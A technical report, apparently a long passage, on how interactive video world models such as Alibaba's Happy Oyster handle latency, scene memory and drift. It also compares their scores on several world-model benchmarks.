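Shorter blocks reduce the first part, but each block also needs a fixed amount of time for work such as the extra pass that stores it in the cache. Suppose generating a block takes 0.1 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per latent frame, and decoding and sending take 0.1 seconds. These timings are invented for illustration.

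| Video frames in a block | The block lasts | Generating it takes | Longest delay after a key press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 s | 0.20 s | The video stalls |
| 8 | 0.33 s | 0.30 s | 0.73 s |
| 16 | 0.67 s | 0.50 s | 1.27 s |

The shortest block is too short to use because it takes longer to generate than to watch. Eight frames is the best choice here, though each block is generated only just fast enough. Generating far ahead of the player would create a safety margin, but it would also delay the response to each key press, because the player would first have to watch the video already generated.

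Block length also affects quality. Zhu and colleagues compared blocks of three latent frames with single latent frames. With their own training method, visual quality hardly changed (6.33 against 6.20), but the score for following instructions fell from 56 to 42 with single frames. With Self Forcing's starting point, the instruction score fell from 38 to −4 and the motion score from 24 to 2, so the video almost stopped moving. Short blocks therefore work only with careful training. The blocks used by He and colleagues are also three latent frames long, or 12 frames of video, which last 0.48 seconds at 25 frames a second.

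The only public clue to the length of Happy Oyster's blocks is the four-second interval for rewinding, which fal's documentation calls "4s blocks". If the model also generates video in these blocks, a typed instruction could take four seconds to have any effect. That delay would be acceptable for a plot twist but hard to reconcile with Alibaba's claim that the world responds "immediately". More likely, each four-second unit contains several shorter blocks, and the system saves its state once per unit. Adventure mode must in any case use shorter blocks, since no one could steer a running character with a four-second delay.

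The 50 milliseconds that fal advertises for its hosting system is slightly longer than one frame at 24 frames a second. A model that generates video in half-second blocks cannot respond to every key press that quickly, however fast the network connection is.

### Decoding, streaming and measured speed

Decoding, the step that turns each block into pictures, can take a large share of the time. LingBot-World 2.0 uses separate workers for it, so the main network can start on the next block while they decode the previous one. The system sends each picture as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for the whole block. Both measures shorten the last part of the delay, but the player still has to wait for a new block to begin.

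The Matrix-Game 2.0 paper reports how much each shortcut sped up generation. With a decoder that reuses earlier results, the model ran at 15.5 frames a second. Removing the control modules from half of the network's layers raised this to 21.0, and cutting the denoising steps from four to three raised it to 25.2. Most quality scores barely changed, but the score for object consistency fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

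| System | Parameters | Resolution | Frames per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, before distillation | 1.3 billion | 832 × 480 | 0.78 | One H100 |
| Causal Forcing | 1.3 billion | 832 × 480 | 17 | One H100 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 1.8 billion | 640 × 352 | 25 | One H100 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 14 billion | 720p | 60 | Several GPUs, number not stated |
| Happy Oyster | Not disclosed | 480p or 720p in Directing mode | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

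The speeds are not directly comparable. Causal Forcing's 17 frames a second is just fast enough for its own videos, which have 81 frames in five seconds, but would be too slow for video at 24 frames a second. LingBot-World 2.0 reaches 60 frames a second by using a second, lightweight model, the refiner, which enlarges the decoded pictures and then inserts new frames between them. Some of the 60 frames are therefore probably interpolated. Interpolated frames make motion smoother, but they don't make the model respond to keys any sooner, and Gao and colleagues don't report how long that response takes. They say the system needs substantial computing resources, and they offer a smaller version with 1.3 billion parameters for users with a single GPU.

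Matrix-Game 2.0 uses a whole H100 for a fairly small model, and video at 720p and 24 frames a second has about four times as many pixels per second as it produces. On this rough comparison, each 720p Happy Oyster session probably occupies more than one H100, unless Alibaba compresses the video much more heavily or generates it at a lower resolution and enlarges it. The title of *ABot-World-0* mentions "a Single Desktop GPU", so Alibaba clearly has engineers who can make this kind of model cheaper to run. It is unknown whether Happy Oyster has benefited from that work.

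### Generating sound with the picture

IT之家 reported that Adventure mode produces sound and picture together, which could describe either of two designs. In one, a single network denoises a sound latent alongside the video latent, and each can attend to the other, so the sound of a footstep can coincide with the foot landing. In the other, one model generates the video first, and a second model adds matching sound before the system sends both. Alibaba calls the architecture "natively multimodal", which fits the first design better but may refer only to the inputs.

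Sound involves much less data than video. At 48,000 samples a second, a common rate for digital audio, a block of 0.67 seconds contains 32,000 samples per channel, compared with 44 million picture values at 720p. The network that generates sound can still be large. *AlayaWorld* started from LTX-2.3, a model with 22 billion parameters that handles both sound and video, and removed the audio module, which left about 13 billion. Matrix-Game 2.0 and LingBot-World 2.0 are also described purely as video generators, so their speeds don't include the time needed to generate sound.

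Sound and picture are generated together in the same blocks, so a player who jumps just after a block has begun will see and hear the landing late. A program that added sound separately could in principle avoid part of the delay by playing a jumping noise at the moment of the key press, but the noise would then come before the jump.

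## How the scene is kept consistent over minutes

Suppose a player walks down the rainy cyberpunk street for a minute. If the model drifts, the neon signs slowly become too bright, the wet pavement loses its texture and the edges of the buildings soften. The player would notice this without turning round. A model that lacks scene memory may keep the picture sharp but show a bank where the noodle stall was when the player turns back.

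Drift and a lack of scene memory can occur separately. For example, a model that generates a crisp new street at every turn has no drift, but it also has no scene memory. Improving scene memory can worsen drift, because a model that relies more on its earlier output also copies more of the errors in it.

### Why errors build up in one direction

Each position in a latent holds several numbers, called channels. *LongForcing* tracked the average of each channel through 20 long videos. The averages moved further from their early values as the videos went on, and a given channel tended to move the same way in different videos. Drift is therefore partly a consistent bias rather than random errors that cancel out. This fits the oversaturated look that long generated videos often develop.

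Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-Game 3.0*, the report on the successor to Matrix-Game 2.0, use the network's own errors to train it against drift. During training they store the difference δ between each latent the network predicts and the correct one. They then add stored errors to the real video that serves as history:

x̃ = x + γ · δ

Here x is the real latent, γ sets the size of the error and x̃ is the damaged latent that the network receives. The network must still predict the correct continuation, so it learns to restore an overexposed sign to its normal brightness. Unlike the random noise in diffusion forcing, these errors are ones the network itself makes.

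*LongForcing* also lists drift scores for Happy Oyster, from 60-second runs in WorldRoamBench. Happy Oyster scored 20.6 and Google DeepMind's interactive world model Genie 3 scored 32.1, where lower is better. But these scores include a penalty for not responding to the controls:

reported drift = 100 · (1 − p · (1 − d))

Here d is the drift itself and p is the model's control rate, which was 0.97 for Happy Oyster and 0.80 for Genie 3. Solving for d gives 0.18 for Happy Oyster and 0.15 for Genie 3, so Happy Oyster's picture decayed slightly more, and its better score came from its higher control rate.

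### What it would cost to keep everything

According to the June press coverage, Happy Oyster uses "continuous state reuse", meaning that it carries forward attention states from earlier video. The closest published equivalent is the attention cache. As long as the cache still holds the keys and values from when the noodle stall was in view, the model can use them to draw the stall again.

*WorldKV* (Yi, Kim et al., 2026) found that a cache can act as scene memory even in a model not trained to use it that way. Matrix-Game 2.0 was trained on short clips and normally keeps six latent frames, about one second of video. When the researchers let it attend to its whole history, it reproduced views from much earlier. They also found that as the camera turned back left after turning right, the attention weights moved to the older blocks that showed the same direction.

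The difficulty is the size of the cache. Alibaba has not published Happy Oyster's dimensions, but those of Wan, its open video generator, give a rough idea. The version with 14 billion parameters has 40 layers, and its keys and values are each 5,120 numbers long. For every token, the cache needs:

2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes

The first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes used to store each value. Reported cache sizes for two models of similar size agree fairly well with this result. Yi and colleagues' figures imply 0.73 megabytes per token for LingBot-World-Fast, from the first generation of LingBot-World, and those in *Quant VideoGen* (2026) imply 0.89 for LongCat-Video, another video model.

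The next step is to count the tokens. Wan's encoder uses the same compression as the earlier example. According to *Wan* (2025), the network then groups the latent positions two by two, so each token covers 16 by 16 pixels. A latent frame of 720p video has 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens, and video at 24 frames a second has six latent frames per second:

6 × 3,600 × 0.82 MB ≈ 17.7 GB per second of video

An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache would fill it in under five seconds even if the model took no space. One minute would need about 1.1 terabytes, and the three minutes that Alibaba advertised for directed video would need 3.2.

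*CORAL-KV* (2026) reports that Tencent's HY-World 1.5, which has 8 billion parameters, uses 46.71 gigabytes of memory for 285 frames of nearly 720p video. At 24 frames a second, that is about 3.9 gigabytes per second of video. A minute would take more than 230 gigabytes at that rate, though Happy Oyster may need much less.

A full cache also slows the model down, because every new block has to attend to everything in the cache. Yi and colleagues measured LingBot-World-Fast at 8.87 frames a second at the start of a one-minute video and 3.61 at the end. Carrying attention states forward is therefore only part of an explanation for Happy Oyster's stability, and it is still unclear which states the model keeps.

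### Keeping only part of the past

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which keeps the latest blocks and deletes the rest. Self Forcing keeps 21 latent frames by default, or about five seconds of video. In the Wan example, 21 latent frames of 720p video would occupy 62 gigabytes and last only three and a half seconds. The window keeps motion smooth and memory use constant, but once the stall has been out of view for longer than the window, the model has no stored frames of it to copy.

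Compressing the cache makes room for more history. *Quant VideoGen* stores most of the cache with two bits per number instead of 16. It first groups similar tokens and subtracts each group's average, so only small differences remain to be rounded. This shrinks the cache up to sevenfold and adds less than 4% to the generation time. On LongCat-Video, plain two-bit rounding lowered the subject-consistency score from 95.5 to 70.6, while the grouped version scored 94.1. Sevenfold compression would still leave the Wan example with about 150 gigabytes per minute.

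Compressing the cache saves memory but can make the video drift. In the *CORAL-KV* experiments, small errors in a compressed cache grew as the video went on, until surfaces looked too smooth and shapes were distorted.

Many systems also keep one or more early frames permanently. Wang and colleagues offer this as an option in Matrix-Game 3.0, which uses the first latent frame as a fixed reference for the scene's style and general appearance. Such a frame can stop the neon from growing brighter over several minutes, with almost no extra computation. But it shows only the opening view, so it can't help with a side street the player found later. It can also influence the model too strongly. *AlayaWorld* takes this frame from a distant part of the video during training, because a nearby one would let the model continue from it and follow the camera controls less closely.

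The June reviews describe an "identity card", a stored record of a character's appearance. It might work like a frame that the model keeps permanently, which would explain how a detective could keep the same coat for three minutes while the streets behind him changed.

### Finding earlier views by camera position

When a player turns back toward the stall, the model needs the few old frames that show it, wherever they are in the history. HY-World 1.5, described in *WorldPlay* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), therefore combines a short window of recent frames with retrieval of older ones. For each new block of 16 frames, it takes the most recent blocks, then searches the older ones for views that overlap with the current one and were taken from a nearby position.

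Matrix-Game 3.0 also compares views, using the share of the space in front of the current camera that an older camera could see:

overlap = volume visible to both cameras / volume visible to the current camera

If two cameras with 90-degree views stand in the same spot and one is turned 45 degrees from the other, their views overlap by about half. Computing the exact volumes is slow, so Wang and colleagues scatter sample points through the current view and count how many fall inside the old one. The search still takes longer as the history grows.

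Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this method's overlap calculation ignores walls. A frame from the next alley can therefore count as overlapping almost perfectly with the current view, even though a building hides everything the two have in common.

Retrieval also requires the camera's position, which key presses alone do not give. Holding W may move the player one metre in a kitchen and ten in a desert. Sun and colleagues trained HY-World 1.5 on both keys and camera positions for this reason. The commands fal documented for Happy Oyster contain no distances or angles, so Alibaba would have to estimate positions if it used retrieval. Rough estimates may be enough, since Yi and colleagues added up the key presses in Matrix-Game 2.0 to get an approximate position, and retrieval based on it worked well.

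The test used 60 routes that returned to an earlier view. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely the images from the two visits match, pixel by pixel. An increase of three decibels means about half the squared error.

| Model and method | Frames per second | PSNR between visits |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World-Fast, sliding window | 5.05 | 12.2 dB |
| LingBot-World-Fast, full cache | 2.36 | 15.9 dB |
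| LingBot-World-Fast, retrieval | 4.78 | 15.7 dB |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, sliding window | 18.87 | 11.4 dB |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, full cache | 7.82 | 13.7 dB |
| Matrix-Game 2.0, retrieval | 16.25 | 14.1 dB |

Retrieval gave nearly all the benefit of the full cache and ran almost as fast as the sliding window. With Matrix-Game 2.0, it did better than the full cache, perhaps because that model never learned to handle a long history. Even the best results are far from a faithful copy, since 16 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 16% of the full brightness range.

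Yi and colleagues move old keys and values out of the attention window and store them in compressed form. HY-World 1.5 instead recomputes the keys and values of the frames it retrieves, so it only needs to store their latents. With the compression figures used earlier, a latent frame of 720p video has 230,400 numbers and takes about 0.46 megabytes, while its keys and values take 2.9 gigabytes. Three minutes of latents fit into half a gigabyte.

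This also suggests how Happy Oyster could let users rewind to any four-second mark. Saving a full cache at every mark would take an impractical amount of storage. Alibaba could instead store the latents and rebuild a short cache from the ones just before the chosen mark, though it has not said that it does.

### Making the model use what it retrieves

A retrieved frame only helps if the network gives it enough weight. Each token has a marker for its position in time, and a frame from two minutes ago may be further back than any in the network's training data. Sun and colleagues change the markers on retrieved frames so that they appear recent. On routes of at least 250 frames that doubled back along the same path, this raised the PSNR from 14.0 to 16.3 decibels.

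Wang and colleagues did the opposite and kept the true times, so that the network could distinguish an old view from the last few frames. However, the time markers repeat periodically, so a distant frame can look like a current one. They gave each part of the attention mechanism a slightly different period to make this rarer. Neither paper compares the two choices in the same model.

Distillation can also destroy scene memory. If the slow teacher model receives only a short clip, nothing in its input favors the old noodle stall over a plausible new bank, and the fast student model is trained to match its output. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the teacher the same retrieved frames as the student. The distilled HY-World 1.5 reached 18.9 decibels on the return routes, up from 16.3 before distillation.

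### Storing the shape of the scene

The other published approach is to record where the surfaces are. For every frame it generates, AlayaWorld estimates the distance to each pixel and stores these distances with the picture and the camera position. When the camera moves, the system projects the old pixels into the new view:

u′ = P_new( P_old⁻¹(u, D(u)) )

Here u is a pixel in the old frame and D(u) is its estimated distance. P_old⁻¹ turns the pixel into a point in space, and P_new gives the position u′ where that point appears in the new camera's view. If two points land on the same pixel, the nearer one hides the other.

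AlayaWorld combines up to ten old frames in this way, chosen to cover as much of the new view as possible. The result is a patchy picture of the street from the new angle. The network uses this picture as a guide and fills in the gaps itself. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) describes a related system that retrieves patches of old frames instead of whole ones. Both systems generate video, unlike HY-World 2.0, which produces 3D scenes as files.

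Projection handles walls better than comparing camera views does, but it depends on accurate distance estimates. If the system places the stall two metres too far back, the stall will appear in the wrong spot from every new angle. Moving objects are also a problem, because the stored points show where a taxi used to be.

Sun and colleagues argue that retrieving frames is more robust. In their tests, HY-World 1.5 reached 18.9 decibels on the return routes, while Gen3C, which stores geometry, reached 15.4. Much of that gap comes from distillation, which makes the comparison less decisive. Before distillation, HY-World 1.5 reached 16.3 decibels and was slightly behind Gen3C on a second measure of similarity (0.425 against 0.431).

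### How well Happy Oyster remembers a place

In *SceneMemBench*, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested Happy Oyster through its public web service. They gave eight models the same 60 opening pictures, each with a description and a route that led away from the opening view and back. On half the routes, the camera returned to a view it had already shown, either by reversing a turn or by completing a full circle. On the rest, it showed the same part of the scene from a new position, for example by moving forward and then turning around. The second kind of route is harder because the model can't copy an earlier picture.

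Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model that can interpret images, compared the opening frame with the frame on return. It scored the pair from 0 to 1 on whether they showed the same place, whether their colours and materials matched, and whether their layouts matched.

| System | Old view: place | Old view: appearance | Old view: layout | New view: place | New view: appearance | New view: layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
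| Genie 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| **Happy Oyster** | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The two remaining models, SANA-WM and Zing-World 0.5, scored below 0.35 on every measure. Happy Oyster usually brought back a recognisable place but changed many of its details. A player would probably find the same street again, but with different signs and perhaps a door in another position. Happy Oyster scored clearly below Genie 3 and also below the open HY-World 1.5 when returning to an old view, though it was close to HY-World 1.5 from new positions. Each score averages only 30 cases, so a gap such as 0.44 against 0.43 is too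 small to be meaningful.

Every comparison used the opening frame, so a system that always kept that frame would have had an advantage. The test does not show whether Happy Oyster can reproduce a shop that the player first saw halfway through. Keeping early frames is not enough to score well, though. LingBot-World 2.0 and Zing-World 0.5 both combine them with a sliding window, and both scored poorly. The two open models that scored higher than Happy Oyster on old views, HY-World 1.5 and Matrix-Game 3.0, retrieve frames by camera position. Happy Oyster may do the same, but its scores alone can't show how it works.

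A model can also score low because it took the wrong route or the picture decayed on the way, rather than because it forgot the scene. Si and colleagues separated these causes in a second test, with 600 recorded routes through 33 scenes built in Unreal Engine. They loaded the same recorded video into each model's memory and had the model generate only the final turn. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best layout scores from new positions in this test, although it had done badly when it generated the whole journey. The test covered only the six open models, so it is unclear how much of Happy Oyster's weakness is due to memory.

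The researchers also checked that the models were using the recorded past and not just guessing well. When they removed the early part of the recording for one route that turned away and back, the similarity between the region HY-World 1.5 generated and the correct one fell from 0.72 to 0.41.

There is some doubt about the judging because a Google model rated Google's Genie 3. Human raters broadly supported the model's preferences but agreed with it less on some of the new-view tasks. Si and colleagues also could not control which version of Happy Oyster the website ran. Their routes lasted no longer than a minute, so the results provide little evidence about scene memory over three minutes.

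### Objects that change out of sight

When the camera returns to a street, the street should look the same only if nothing should have changed in the meantime. In *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, not including Happy Oyster, on scenes where something happens while the camera is turned away, such as ice melting or powder pouring. They used 360 reference clips, 196 from Unreal Engine and 164 filmed indoors.

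Chen and colleagues looked at the frames after the camera returns to an object, and multiplied the share in which software detects the object by the average confidence of those detections. HY-World 1.5 scored highest with 0.582, while LingBot-World scored 0.381 and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 0.157. LTX-Video reached 0.330 largely because its camera hardly moved, so the object never left the picture. The measure is also lenient, because an ice cube that should have melted but had not could still count as detected. The researchers therefore had another model answer questions about each video, including whether the object had kept its identity and state. HY-World 1.5 passed 55.6% of these memory questions.

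Retrieval and stored geometry are poorly suited to tracking changes that happen out of view, such as ice melting. Both supply the ice as it looked when the player turned away, and the network has to predict how far it has melted since. SceneMemBench doesn't show whether Happy Oyster can do this, because it recorded its routes in static scenes and scored how similar two views were.

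## How Happy Oyster scores in comparative tests

SceneMemBench measured only how much of a scene stays the same when the camera returns to it. Three broader benchmarks also scored Happy Oyster on how well it followed the controls, its picture quality and its physics. Fudan University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan published *WBench* in May 2026. Alibaba's AMAP lab and three Chinese universities produced *WorldRoamBench* and revised it in September. *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reported on the longest sessions.

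| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WBench* | 20 | 289, of which Happy Oyster took 158 | 10 to 45 seconds |
| *WorldRoamBench* | 12 | 1,006 | 10 to 60 seconds |
| *LongWM-Bench* | 12 | 300 | 60 to 180 seconds |

Happy Oyster followed movement keys well and was especially good at keeping a character in view. Its picture quality was ordinary for this kind of model, and its memory of places got much worse after half a minute. It followed physical rules more often than most open models, but still failed about half of the tests involving walls, falls and collisions.

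### How the researchers ran the model

The first two teams had no programming interface for Happy Oyster, so they automated its website. For *WBench*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code controlled a Chrome browser. It entered the description, uploaded the opening picture, chose first or third person and waited for the world to load. It then held each movement key for five seconds and downloaded the video. A typical test had four such turns and lasted 20 seconds.

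*WorldRoamBench* used a script that sent Happy Oyster a command every 1/24 of a second, to match its frame rate. The downloaded videos often began with a loading screen or a pause, so *WorldRoamBench* cut everything before the first frame that responded to a command. This also removed the delay between the first key press and the response, so a model that always reacted one second late could score as well as one that reacted at once. The other two benchmarks do not measure delay either, and Alibaba's claim that the world responds "immediately" remains untested.

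*WBench* came out before version 1.0, so its scores are for the April preview. Its appendix mixes up the two modes, but the recorded videos follow the movement keys, so the researchers probably used the exploration mode. *WorldRoamBench* does not give a version number for Happy Oyster.

All three benchmarks have authors with a stake in the results. AMAP and Alibaba Token Hub, which makes Happy Oyster, are separate parts of Alibaba, but *LongWM-Bench* has authors at Token Hub. Meituan developed LongCat-Video, one of the models in *WBench*, and helped develop another. A result is more trustworthy when it appears in both *WBench* and one of the Alibaba-linked benchmarks.

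### Scoring the camera's path

To score movement, *WBench* compares the camera's path with the path it should have taken. A program called MegaSaM estimates the camera's position and direction in every frame from changes in the picture. If the key was W, the correct path is a straight line forwards, equal in length to the distance the camera actually covered. A model is therefore not penalised for taking small steps, unless it barely moves at all.

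The next step was to place 20 evenly spaced points along each of the two paths for every turn and compare them in pairs. The accuracy is:

accuracy = 1 − ½ · ( position error / path length + angle error / total rotation )

The position error is the average distance between paired points, and the angle error is the average difference in camera direction. Each fraction can be at most 1. The final score is the average of this accuracy and repeatability, which is measured by comparing turns that used the same key or opposite keys.

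Suppose the camera travels 10 units and is on average 1 unit off course, and that it rotates 60 degrees in total with an average error of 12 degrees. The error fractions are 0.1 and 0.2, which gives an accuracy of 0.85. If the repeatability is 0.95, the final score is 0.90, or 90 on the benchmark's scale. A test with no comparable turns automatically gets full marks for repeatability, so some scores are too high.

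Happy Oyster scored 85.1 for navigation, second among the 20 models. Tencent's open HY-World 1.5 came first with 87.5, and Genie 3 scored 73.3. In one test, the key commands were to walk forwards, turn right twice and turn left once. Happy Oyster and HY-World 1.5 moved correctly throughout, whereas HunyuanVideo 1.5, a general video generator that received the commands as text, turned the wrong way twice.

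| *WBench* score | Happy Oyster | Genie 3 | HY-World 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.1 |
| Match to the described setting | 74.2 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Navigation | 85.1 | 73.3 | 87.5 |
| Consistency | 84.3 | 82.6 | 86.9 |
| Physics | 63.5 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Small differences in these scores mean little. *World-in-Context*, which the Token Hub team published in October, has its own table of *WBench* results. It lists HY-World 1.5 at 86.8 for navigation instead of 87.5, and YUME 1.5, another open model, at 71.4 instead of 72.0. Both models' scores in the other four categories are unchanged, so the difference probably comes from how the navigation scoring was run or revised.

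### Checking every command

A model that briefly ignores a key and then overcorrects may still bring the camera to roughly the right place, so *WorldRoamBench* checks individual commands as well as the camera's overall path. It estimates the camera's movement over every four frames, about a sixth of a second for Happy Oyster, and works out which keys would normally produce that movement.

Here is an invented example with ten such intervals. The player walks forwards for five intervals and then turns right for five.

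| Interval | Command | What the camera does | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Forwards | Moves forwards | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Forwards | Moves forwards and turns right | No | Yes |
| 6 | Turn right | Moves forwards | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | Turn right | Turns right | Yes | Yes |

The exact accuracy is 8/10, or 80%. The partial accuracy is 9/10, or 90%, because the fifth interval includes both the requested movement and an unwanted one. For first-person tests, the action score is the average of these two figures and a path score similar to the one in *WBench*. If the path score were 88, the action score would be (80 + 90 + 88) / 3 = 86.

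Happy Oyster scored 85.9 for exact accuracy, 90.0 for partial accuracy and 88.8 for the path, an average of 88.2. Genie 3 also scored 88.8 for the path, but only 62.0 for exact accuracy and 78.1 for partial accuracy. A player would therefore find that Happy Oyster follows commands much more accurately, even though the two models' paths look equally good as a whole. Both *WBench* and *WorldRoamBench* put Happy Oyster well ahead of Genie 3 on this, so it is one of the more reliable findings.

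However, Happy Oyster ranked sixth of 12 for first-person action, a measure of how well models follow commands, behind five open models led by Matrix-Game 3.0 with 91.3. The gap is small enough to depend on the measuring tools. When *WorldRoamBench* compared six ways of estimating the camera's movement on the same videos, the best obtainable exact accuracy averaged between 69% and 80%, depending on the method.

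*LongWM-Bench* sets harder tasks, which average about 41 turns each and include many combinations of keys. Happy Oyster turned the camera in the right direction in 93% of the relevant segments, ranking third of 11 models, but moved it in the right direction in only 80%, ranking sixth. Obstacles may explain part of the difference, because a character that correctly stops at a wall still counts as failing to move forwards.

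All these tests use a fixed list of key presses, regardless of what appears on the screen. A real player would notice the character veering towards a ditch and steer away. According to *LongWM-Bench*, the benchmark *PlayWorld* (Ding et al., 2026) instead uses an agent that adapts its actions to what it sees. Such a test could show whether a player can still reach a goal when the controls are slightly inaccurate, which matters more in a game than whether every key press has a perfect effect.

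### Keeping the character in view

Happy Oyster came first of five models in the third-person part of *WorldRoamBench*, with an overall score of 70.7. *WorldRoamBench* averages the scores for action, vision, physics and memory and multiplies the result by the control rate, so the overall score depends heavily on this rate. The control rate is the share of tests in which the character stays continuously visible and trackable. A test fails if the character disappears, jumps to another place or suddenly changes size. The averages below are calculated from the published component scores.

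| Model | Average of the four scores | Control rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happy Oyster** | 73.3 | 96.4% | 70.7 |
| Genie 3 | 73.8 | 83.8% | 61.9 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 71.2 | 53.8% | 38.3 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 70.7 | 39.7% | 28.1 |
| LingBot-World | 66.8 | 35.5% | 23.7 |

Without the multiplication, Genie 3 would be slightly ahead of Happy Oyster, and the first four models would be within about three points of one another. Alibaba employees helped choose this formula, so it is reasonable to ask whether it favours Alibaba's product. But some penalty is clearly justified, because if the detective vanishes during a chase, the player can no longer control him, however good the street looks.

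*WBench* supports the finding with a different measure. It scores how steadily the character stays in the same part of the picture, and lowers the score when the character is missing. Happy Oyster scored 75.0, compared with 62.5 for HY-World 1.5, 54.5 for Genie 3 and 13.3 for Matrix-Game 3.0. The first LingBot-World scored higher, with 90.9, but it is easier to keep a character in the same place when less is moving, and only 66% of its videos contained much motion, compared with 94% of Happy Oyster's.

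This measure also accounts for Happy Oyster's lead over Genie 3 in the *WBench* consistency score, which averages eight measures. Without this measure, Genie 3 would lead by 86.6 to 85.7.

Happy Oyster also scored highest in *WorldRoamBench* for preserving the character's identity and appearance, with 81.1 against 78.0 for Genie 3. The researchers suggest that Alibaba may have trained the model specifically for third-person play. This is a guess, since they had no access to the training data, but it would fit the model's unusually high control rate. They found no explicit setting for first or third person in HY-World 1.5 or either version of LingBot-World, so those models had to infer the perspective from the opening picture and their training.

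### Picture quality and the described setting

The three benchmarks give conflicting results on whether Happy Oyster or Genie 3 produces the better picture. All three use MUSIQ, a neural network that rates qualities such as sharpness and noise without a reference picture. Happy Oyster scored higher in *WBench*, by 63.9 to 59.3, but Genie 3 scored higher in the first-person tests of *WorldRoamBench*, by 54.5 to 49.0. In *LongWM-Bench* the two were nearly equal, at 63.9 for Happy Oyster and 64.6 for Genie 3. The tests used different scenes and session lengths, and perhaps different versions of the products, so neither model has a dependable lead.

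Compared with the open models, Happy Oyster's picture is unremarkable. It ranked eighth of 12 for first-person vision in *WorldRoamBench* and last of five in third person. In 60-second sessions, its quality tended to dip after about five seconds and then partly recover. A comparison of the first and last frames would have missed this, so the researchers compared the best and worst three-second stretches of each video:

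drift = (best − worst) / best

Happy Oyster was fairly stable by this measure. Its aesthetic score fell by 19% on average, the third-smallest drop among the 12 models. Its weakness is therefore more its overall picture quality than a gradual decline in that quality.

*WBench* also tests whether a world matches its description, including parts that the opening picture doesn't show, which might include a river behind the camera. An AI model that can interpret images judged whether the visible scenery stayed the same and whether any of the hidden things appeared. Happy Oyster scored 57.4, against 61.1 for Genie 3 and 89.0 for Kling 3.0, a conventional video generator.

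*WBench* judged only the first turn, which gave Happy Oyster five seconds to show the river. If that turn was a walk forwards, the river should have stayed out of sight. But Kling 3.0 had the same check, so the short time cannot explain the whole gap. *WBench* suggests that world models lose some ability to follow descriptions because their training concentrates on navigation.

### Physics scores

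Happy Oyster ranked 14th of 20 for physics in *WBench* but second of 12 in first person in *WorldRoamBench*. The first LingBot-World scored higher than Happy Oyster in *WBench*, 71.2 to 63.5, but much lower in *WorldRoamBench*, 31.1 to 61.4.

The two teams tested different things. *WBench* used AI models to look for implausible events and distorted objects in ordinary navigation videos. A calm, well-drawn video can score well on such a test because little in it can go wrong. Across the 20 models tested, physics scores correlated strongly with video quality (0.84) and hardly at all with navigation (−0.15).

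*WorldRoamBench* deliberately steers the player into walls, over edges and past mirrors. This is closer to what happens in a game, where players constantly run into things. The physics score combines mechanics (collisions, passing through solid objects, deformation and gravity), optics (reflections and shadows) and, in first person, the stability of three-dimensional shapes.

| *WorldRoamBench* physics score | Happy Oyster, first person | Genie 3, first person | Happy Oyster, third person | Genie 3, third person |
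|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 45.5 | 61.5 | 52.1 | 70.7 |
| Optics | 67.5 | 60.6 | 85.7 | 63.6 |
| 3D shapes | 71.2 | 77.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Average | 61.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 | 67.2 |

Happy Oyster failed more than half of the mechanics tests in first person, most of which are pass-or-fail. The ten open models did far worse, and none scored above 8. Genie 3 was clearly better than Happy Oyster at mechanics from both viewpoints.

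Happy Oyster's narrow third-person lead over Genie 3 comes from the optics tests, and the benchmark has only 34 of those across both viewpoints. A few different verdicts on shadows or reflections could reverse the order. The researchers also excluded videos without usable movement, so they did not judge every model on exactly the same tests.

*LongWM-Bench* used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to rate each video from 1 to 5 against a checklist for the scene, then converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. Happy Oyster scored 50.7 for physical behaviour such as gravity and collisions, compared with 67.4 for Genie 3 and 8.2 for Matrix-Game 3.0. However, Genie 3's sessions stopped after 60 seconds, so it had less time to make mistakes, and Google makes both Genie 3 and the model that rated it.

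The open model Alaya-EVOKE did better than Happy Oyster in this test on physical behaviour, where it scored 63.1, and at showing correct cause and effect, such as a lamp casting a shadow. But it was much worse at following the controls, and turned the camera correctly in only 43% of the relevant segments.

All 12 models scored poorly on processes that should continue by themselves, such as ice melting or smoke drifting. Happy Oyster scored 21.8, slightly above Genie 3's 21.6, and the best model, DreamX-World, scored 35.7. If the ratings were converted to scores linearly, Happy Oyster's average rating was about 1.9 out of 5.

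### What happens in longer sessions

*WorldRoamBench* divides its action, vision and memory tests by length. Happy Oyster followed commands about equally well at all lengths, but its memory of the scene got much worse once sessions passed 30 seconds.

| First-person score | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Oyster, action | 88.7 | 88.9 | 87.0 |
| Happy Oyster, vision | 69.2 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
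| Happy Oyster, memory | 67.1 | 62.7 | 41.3 |
| Genie 3, memory | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |

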